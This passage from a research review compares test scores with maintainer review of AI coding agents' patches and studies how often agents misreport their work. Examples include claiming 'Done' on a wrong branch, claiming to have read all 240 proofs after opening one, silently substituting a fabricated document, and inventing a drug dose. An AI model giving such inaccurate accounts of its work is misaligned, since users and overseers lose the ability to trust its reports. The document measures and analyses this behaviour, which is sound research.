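The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch. The first was a core functionality failure, meaning that the patch didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs. The second was that the patch broke other code in the project. Only these two reasons contradict the test result. The third was code quality, which covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards.

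The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more faulty functionality among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality further, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stressed that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

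The re-testing studies of SWE-bench Verified, with main figures of roughly 11% to 20%, are therefore a better guide to how many passing patches are broken than "roughly half", which does not measure that. A maintainer's objection about function is also less certain than a failed test, because the maintainers had no tests to run and were mostly predicting from the code that a patch would misbehave. To confirm such a prediction, somebody would have to find an input that triggers the fault.

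*SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, more clearly separates whether a patch works from its other qualities. It had two automated judges rate one patch for each of 353 tasks from 0 to 100, and sent the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points to a security expert. The expert found that 29 of the 41 did not fully enforce the underlying security requirement. Those 29 included 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests. This 8% is probably a minimum, because the expert didn't see patches that both judges had wrongly approved.

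### The smaller study of whole-work review

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared test scores with a review of everything a contribution needs, including tests and documentation. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its contributions, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

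| Problem found | 4 contributions that passed the tests | 11 that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 100% |
| Inadequate tests | 4 | 91% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 64% |

Three of the four passing contributions did what the task required but still needed work. Problems outside core function were about as common in contributions that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the test result gave little indication of whether the rest of the work was done. Four contributions are too few to support a stronger conclusion. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing contribution mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate was a rough judgement by people who don't maintain the projects.

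None of the 15 contributions in the earlier study was acceptable, while around half of the passing patches in the later study were. These figures can't show improvement because the tasks and review criteria differed. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one. The earlier reviewers also counted missing tests as a problem, while the later maintainers ignored them. Missing tests were the only problem found in all four of the earlier contributions that passed.

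### Whether the gap is closing

In the maintainer study, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, so the gap between them seemed to be widening. METR calls this weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points and the result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that wasn't state of the art at release, reduces the estimate to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a widening or a narrowing gap. On scikit-learn alone, the estimate suggests a narrowing gap.

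A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and concluded from the same merge rates that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. When its author predicted each model's rate from the other models' rates, a flat line had a lower average squared error than a rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129). Five data points are far too few to support that conclusion, and a merge rate doesn't show progress from patches that fail the tests to patches that pass them but fail on quality. Commenters also objected that the sample mixed flagship and mid-range models and ended before Claude Opus 4.5, when many of them had noticed a jump.

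METR also converted both scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large factor, but less sure of the exact values, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, which would close even a tenfold gap quickly. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take roughly 8 to 16 months. But the horizon measured by the tests would keep growing in the meantime, and METR's data can't establish how fast the horizon measured by the maintainers grows.

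*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports how 2026 models did on a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a patch. A patch must meet every criterion marked as a blocker to score anything, and the other criteria add to or subtract from its score. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

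One of their tasks shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, and no test of the program's current output would have caught it.

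These scores show that strong models still fell well short of maintainers' standards in June 2026. They don't show whether the gap between tests and review had narrowed, because they combine functional and quality faults into one number. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and a language model grades some of the criteria. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter, reads the results on the hardest tasks as evidence of a sharp acceleration towards December 2025, just after METR's sample ends. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later revision, notes that the revision gives zero to runs in which the model looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

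### Objections to the maintainer study

The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so the study compared the agents' first drafts with human patches that had already been through review. METR accepts this and doesn't claim that the agents couldn't have satisfied the maintainers; it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The result therefore doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do. The lack of feedback is a much weaker defense of the tests, because they passed those same first drafts.

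The maintainers may also have guessed which patches came from AI, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and they may have remembered the human patches their own projects had merged. Either could have made the gap look larger than it is. But METR favoured the agents by excusing missing tests and removing leftover debugging files from their patches. It found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing other patches for the same issue.

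The small number of reviewers is harder to correct for. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the data can't separate those projects' standards from one person's taste. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The direction is the same in all three, but four other maintainers could have produced a noticeably different average. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty because METR treated only the patches as a sample, not the reviewers.

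### What review adds, and what it costs

A reviewer can ask how a patch handles an input that nobody thought to test, and can judge how the patch will affect later work on the code. The reviewer's worries may not come true. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted (undid) Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents showed no clear difference from humans. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only work that somebody had chosen to merge, and a poor design can take longer than 90 days to cause trouble.

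A merge in everyday use is a weak substitute for expert review. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Even a reviewed merge may rest on little evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow code faster and found that, for most merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code.

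Careful review takes a lot of time. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total, although the criteria can then be used to grade any number of patches. METR had its maintainers review only half of the human patches to save time. Those maintainers' verdicts were also much less repeatable than test results, since they rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once merged, though some of those rejections may reflect standards that have risen since.

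Language models would be cheaper reviewers, but they may not be reliable. *MathlibPR* (2026) showed models an earlier draft and the final version of the same contribution to a library of computer-checked mathematics. Both passed the library's automatic build, and the models did barely better than chance at telling which one the maintainers had accepted.

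## Work reports by coding agents in real use

Tests and reviewers can judge a patch, but checking the agent's account of how it made the patch requires comparing that account with a record of the work. Until recently, few such records were public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected them from public GitHub projects whose developers had chosen to log and publish their sessions with coding agents. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, including users' messages, agents' replies and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

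### Reports that users disputed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another logging tool, most of which took place inside a code editor. They looked for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns made visible when the user corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes in total. A second pass with the same model discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two researchers checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

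In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the user wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could belong to several categories. In one case, a user asked an agent to verify, item by item, that "task 211" was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The user then tried to add an IP address and got a database error because the column for it didn't exist.

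The 22.58% is a share of recorded problems, so it doesn't measure how many reports were false. It amounts to about 3,600 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so users objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions.

Misreporting made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. False reports may therefore not have become more frequent, because other problems may have declined faster. The rise in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately. Some of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up 26.66% of the problems, compared with 20.36% in editor sessions.

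### What was wrong with the disputed claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 1,221 of these misreporting annotations against the SWE-chat logs. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. This gave them 395 claims. The records showed what had gone wrong for 339 of these, and two authors independently sorted the claims into four categories.

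| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the work had gone to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", when the output showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A rule about a tool that the tool's own output contradicted |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A repair "already on" a pull request that predated it |

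The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

In the "All clean" case, the agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only one line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error.

The faulty explanation concerned a tool called Fractor, which had not printed its usual completion message. The agent told the user that Fractor never prints the message in dry-run mode, which simulates a run without changing files. The user then showed it dry-run output that contained the message. Most of the 42 claims in this category were less clear-cut. In 25 of them, the agent presented a cause as settled when its observations didn't establish it.

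In the misattribution case, the agent uploaded a repair to a branch, a separate line of development within a project, and said the repair was already part of a specific pull request. That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so the merged code didn't contain it.

Overstated claims of success also usually started from real work. The wrong-branch case involved a pull request from a contributor's fork, the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the necessary changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had created a new branch in the main project, while the pull request still followed a branch in the fork. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts with the main code. Yang and colleagues count this among 110 claims that work was complete when a required part was missing.

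Another 71 claims described behaviour that failed under at least one condition the claim covered. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page's requests always set a limit of 100, so the new default never applied.

In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. In one case, a user's plugin made OpenCode, a coding agent, hang at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and started it on its own with a mock client, which replaced the OpenCode services that the plugin normally talks to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that OpenCode should start normally, but it still hung when the user immediately tried it. The test had covered only the plugin and the mock client. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the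 standalone test passed and that startup in OpenCode remained to be checked. The user would then have known what progress the agent had made and what to try next.

These cases suggest one reason why overstated success dominates. An agent typically ends its work on a small but real success, such as an edit or a passing build, while the user wants to know about a larger outcome. The agent can mislead the user without inventing anything, by treating the small success as enough evidence to report the larger one. Benchmark results fit this explanation. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards working code and confident completion more readily than honest reporting, which is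 harder to measure. Greenblatt made a similar guess about Opus 4.5, but neither account includes a test of the idea.

The researchers' method of finding cases also favours this category. Tang's definition of misreporting centres on premature claims of success, completion or readiness, so the 1,221 annotations were bound to contain many of them. Users also discover overstated success just by trying the product, but they may never notice a miscount or a wrong diagnosis. The 69.3% therefore applies to claims that users challenged and agents admitted, and the share among all unfaithful claims could be quite different.

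### What it took to sort them out

For 286 cases, Yang and colleagues traced everything in the conversation about the disputed claim, from the first delivery of the report to the last step that addressed the problem.

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

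A minority of long cases pulls the means well above the medians. The recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool runs but not the time the user spent reading, thinking or trying the program, so it is a poor measure of the human labour involved.

These figures also don't separate the work caused by the false report from work that was needed anyway. In the wrong-branch case, the follow-up included finding the contributor's fork and sending the changes there, which someone would have had to do even if the agent had reported truthfully from the start. With a truthful report, the user wouldn't have had to discover the problem and the agent could have skipped some of the investigation, but the study has no matching cases with truthful reports to show how much work this would have saved.

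Users were also more often unhappy. A language model labelled 40.28% of their messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The share was still 30.71% without each user's first challenge. Some users were presumably annoyed that the software still didn't work, and would have been even if the report had been honest.

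### How many ordinary reports contain an unfaithful claim

Every case above began with a complaint, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common unfaithful claims are. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or whose scope they couldn't determine, 435 remained. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second author verified the labels.

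A claim counted as faithful if the records fully supported it, including its scope and the version of the work it referred to. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. For example, one agent claimed that installing some packages had created a certain file. The agent never looked for the file, but the claim was accepted because the installation had succeeded and normally creates it. Claims remained undecided when the necessary evidence was unavailable.

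Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. About one in five decided claims were unfaithful (484 of 2,356), judging by the accuracy figures for an automatic detector that the team tested on these reports. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for at most 148 of the 484, so more than two thirds must have come from the 57 reports with three or more.

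The 37% counts reports with small falsehoods the same as reports with serious ones. In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the reader had to press a "Load more" button to see further entries. A user would find that out in seconds and might not mind, whereas a false claim that a repair is running in production could do far more damage. The figure is best read as the share of reports in which a careful reader with access to the log would find something wrong, not the share in which the work had failed.

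Sampling error alone could move the 37.24% figure by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues kept reports with undecided claims in the total, so some unfaithful claims may have gone uncounted. The second author checked existing labels instead of labeling the reports independently, so it is harder to know how often another reader would have disagreed. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of the sampled reports, not as an estimate for the whole of SWE-chat.

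Generalising beyond SWE-chat is harder still. Its users are volunteers and early adopters working on public projects, and it contains no proprietary code. It may also miss many sessions that went badly, because the logging tool links its records to saved code, and a user who discards the agent's work may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could affect their measure of success, which averages 73.2 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. Abandoned sessions may also contain more false reports, but nobody can check this without their logs.

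### Pull-request descriptions compared with the code

The description of a pull request is a work report addressed to a project's reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the code changes they contained. The requests came from AIDev, a public dataset, and dated from December 2024 to July 2025. Reading them all would have taken too long, so the researchers gave each one a similarity score:

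*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope component measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type component measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests or documentation. The last component measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug repair or a new feature. The researchers gave file type the most weight because it offers the most concrete evidence. They classed any pull request that scored below 0.61 as a strong mismatch.

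Suppose the agent describes its one-line page-count patch as "Fix page count, add tests" and gets full marks for scope and task type but none for file type, because it changed no test file. The score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, just below the threshold. If the agent instead writes "Fix page count for all inputs", it can score 1.0 even though the claim is false, because the formula doesn't measure whether the code works.

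Of the 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) fell below the threshold. The rate varied from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified the problems in 432 pull requests that they had judged by hand to be partly or wholly mismatched. In 45.4% of these, the agent described changes that it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had only generic or unfinished text.

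Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a strong mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained statistically significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. They point out that the study is observational and doesn't show that poor descriptions cause rejections.

A plausible alternative explanation for the gap in acceptance rates is that some of the mismatched pull requests were abandoned drafts. The paper's advice to reviewers suggests this, since it includes checking that a pull request contains any changes at all and looking for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer would close an empty draft because it has no code, however honest its description. Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for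 mismatched requests and 82% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that anyone compared the description with the code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests from the same dataset and found that projects merged 57.7% of the accepted ones within six minutes. Only 39.7% of all agent requests received a review or comment from another account. Outcomes also varied greatly between projects, and Gong and colleagues did not adjust for project.

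Two other studies of the same dataset compared agents with people, and neither found a large difference. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, measured how closely descriptions match the messages attached to the individual steps of a change. Agents scored slightly lower than people (0.86 against 0.88), though they did better at describing single steps. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions directly with the code of merged requests and found agents slightly ahead. Both studies measured textual similarity, which mostly shows whether a description and a change concern the same subject. A false claim that a fault is fixed can score about as well as a true one.

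Language models that read the changes have a related weakness. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered accurate change messages to make them false. Models caught wrong file names and components more easily than wrong statements of a change's purpose.

### Why 37% and 1.7% do not contradict each other

The two rates answer different questions about different material.

| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
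|---|---|---|
| Unit | One work report from a session | The description of one pull request |
| What counts | At least one unfaithful claim | A score below 0.61 for the whole description |
| Evidence | The conversation and tool records | The code changes and the type of task |
| Agents | SWE-chat users' agents, mainly Claude Code | Five agents, with Codex supplying 72% of requests |
| Period | 2026 | December 2024 to July 2025 |

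Reports in the first study contained nearly six decided claims on average, and one unfaithful claim was enough to count a report as unfaithful. In the second study, a description with one false sentence could easily score above the threshold and so not count as a mismatch. Gong and colleagues set that threshold using examples they labelled by hand, and they labelled partly accurate descriptions as accurate because they wanted to catch only clear mismatches.

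The evidence used to check a report matters at least as much. Most of the disputed claims in the SWE-chat cases overstated what the work had achieved, and comparing them with the code changes would often miss this. In the wrong-branch case, the code was what the user needed, but it went to the wrong branch. A description of the rebuilt plugin could have matched the edits exactly even though OpenCode still hung.

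The scoring method also missed some of the mismatches it was meant to find. In a validation set of 600 hand-labelled pull requests, its recall was 0.548, or 23 of 42 mismatches. It also flagged eight requests that the annotators had not classed as mismatched. If the same error rates held for all 23,247 requests, correcting for them would raise the 1.7% to only about 2.4%. But the researchers deliberately drew the validation set from different score ranges, so the method may have missed a larger share in the full collection, and this correction doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missed cases.

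The different mix of agents probably explains little of the difference between the two studies. Claude Code, the main agent in SWE-chat, had a strong mismatch in only 2 of its 220 pull requests in the older data, below the overall rate. Its later versions may have behaved differently, and SWE-chat users may have given it harder work, but neither study can separate those effects.

A third figure suggests that the definition accounts for much of the difference. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling the success of a task in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That is almost the same as the pull-request rate and about a twentieth of the 37%, which also comes from SWE-chat. A project measuring how often agents' reports can be relied on would first have to decide whether to count errors such as a wrong description of a "Load more" button.

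## Experiments on whether agents admit unfinished work

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of the SWE-chat reports they sampled, but they could study only the tasks users had set and what the logs had kept. In an experiment, the investigator sets the task and so knows what finishing it involves. If the task is to review 240 files and the agent opens 87, the investigator knows that 153 are left. The investigator can also repeat the task to see how often a false report occurs, and change one condition at a time to see what makes it more likely. However, the results come from a few artificial tasks and may not carry over to ordinary work.

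### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. They define overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that the agent's own record contradicts. This definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions, and it applies whether or not the work turned out well.

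| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm can't trigger its response |
| Release decision for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect proof step |
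| Plan for a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Each task asked for a one-page brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review. Nothing prevented a full review. The tools worked, and even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the proprietary models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used Claude Code. Each model was meant to attempt each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

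A file counted as touched if the agent's tool output included at least one line unique to that file. Seeing only the file's name did not count, but the rule is still generous. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the run counted as complete. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

A program could apply this rule, but reading the agents' reports took judgement, so Smyth and colleagues gave that job to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge received the agent's final message, any report it had saved, and a list of the files it had and hadn't touched. It decided whether the agent had falsely claimed full coverage, left the gap unmentioned, or disclosed it. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. The verdicts are therefore repeatable,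 but a person might not have reached the same ones.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed to have covered every file in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the untouched files in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In the paper's most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

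The unmentioned gaps are often subtler. In a release review, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and the report didn't mention the 85 files the agent had never opened.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs: gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs: gap disclosed |
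|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
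| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the gap.

These rates describe agents' work only on demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues report that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they built larger ones with evidence scattered across connected files. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favourable to Anthropic's models.

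### Whether selective reading explains the result

The 67.9% figure is weak evidence that the agents worked badly, because leaving some files unread can be sensible for a one-page brief. A person planning a team's work wouldn't normally read all 519 documents in the team's backlog, and a security reviewer may find the worst problems faster by searching for risky patterns than by reading every file.

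An agent that reads selectively can say so. In one release review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and used targeted searches for the other 120 or so, which the judge counted as disclosure. In another run of the same task, where selective reading might also have been reasonable, Opus 5 falsely reported that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them.

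The objection is stronger for the 213 runs in which the agent didn't mention the gap. An agent that lists the areas it examined may not mean to suggest that it opened every file. But the task asked how it had scoped the review, so leaving out the unread files is at least a poor answer. If these runs are counted as acceptable, the misleading share falls from 80.4% to 52.8%. Grok-4.6's share falls from 76% to 10%, the lowest of the twelve models, so comparisons between models depend heavily on whether failing to mention the gap counts as misleading.

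The planted defects help show whether the unread files mattered. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review and 32.4% in runs where they touched every file, a ratio of about 1.8. This ratio compares the shares of defects missed, although the paper's discussion describes it as the chance of missing at least one. Agents missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they disclosed their gaps, but readers of those reports could see that there was more to check.

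Some of these differences come from the mix of tasks. For instance, disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to spot. The link between reading and finding is clearer when measured for each defect separately. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if every line needed to recognise it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

An agent can open the right file and still make false claims about it. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, though only the faulty step lacked one. A list of opened files can't reveal such false claims, because the model did open the file.

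### Subagents and unread files

Many coding agents can start subagents, which are additional model sessions that each do part of the work. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six of the models another 1,200 times. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
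| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports when subagents were used. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the overall chance of receiving a misleading report fell by about a third.

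The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret because the incomplete reviews in the two groups differed. With subagents, the average run touched 97% of the files, so many of the remaining gaps were probably small. A subagent may also have skipped something without reporting it to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent could reduce this problem by asking each subagent for a list of the files it opened and comparing the lists with the full set.

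Anthropic made that admission in a system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a model and the model's known problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. Developers report these measurements about their own models. They can examine real traffic that outsiders never see, but they also choose the definition, the sample and the judge.

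Outside tests are useful even when a developer reports progress. OpenAI reported that it had reduced false claims by its model o3 through training that rewarded honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs still ended in a misleading report. This doesn't show that the training failed, because OpenAI's exercises used impossible tasks, while the OverclaimBench reviews could be completed.

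### When the task cannot be finished

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied how agents report on impossible tasks. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading a document, but they broke a tool, supplied the wrong file or asked for a document that didn't exist, so an honest agent would have to report the obstacle.

Guo and colleagues write their criterion as Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*), where *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the final report, *τ* is the record of what happened, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the task looks successful from the report but failed according to the record. They call this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their superiors, but the formula does not require an intention to deceive.

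| Obstacle | What the agent failed to report | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | That it couldn't open the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | That the information was missing | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | That its answer came from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
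| There was no tool for downloading the document | That the download had failed | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download didn't exist | That the download had failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case, an agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, so it chose a specific dose and gave a plausible explanation. When the document that agents were supposed to download didn't exist, they wrote a substitute and passed it off as the original in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute too, but always labelled it as synthetic.

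Some of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had done badly, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Explicitly telling models to avoid guessing and report problems also cut the rates of unreported failure or silent substitution, from 64–83% to 25–50%. A user can make both changes at no cost, but neither replaces checking the record. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are out of date.

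Whether an agent admits that a tool has failed may depend largely on how clearly it can tell. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure; when it was, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

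That is more encouraging than the result from Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools did return error messages. The difference may come from their answer formats and follow-on tasks, which gave agents reasons to carry on after an error. Either way, tool designers can help by making failures unmistakable, because an empty result may otherwise look like an ordinary answer.

### Claims compared with the final state

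A third kind of experiment keeps the task unchanged and examines the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used published runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A program compares the final state of the company's database with the state the task required. If the agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund but the database contains no refund, the claim is false.

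Models from eight families failed 1,730 of the 9,876 runs. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's closing message claimed success. In 753, the agent acknowledged that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to somebody else, and the other 361 were ambiguous. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs, the more relevant figure for a company estimating how many customers would receive one.

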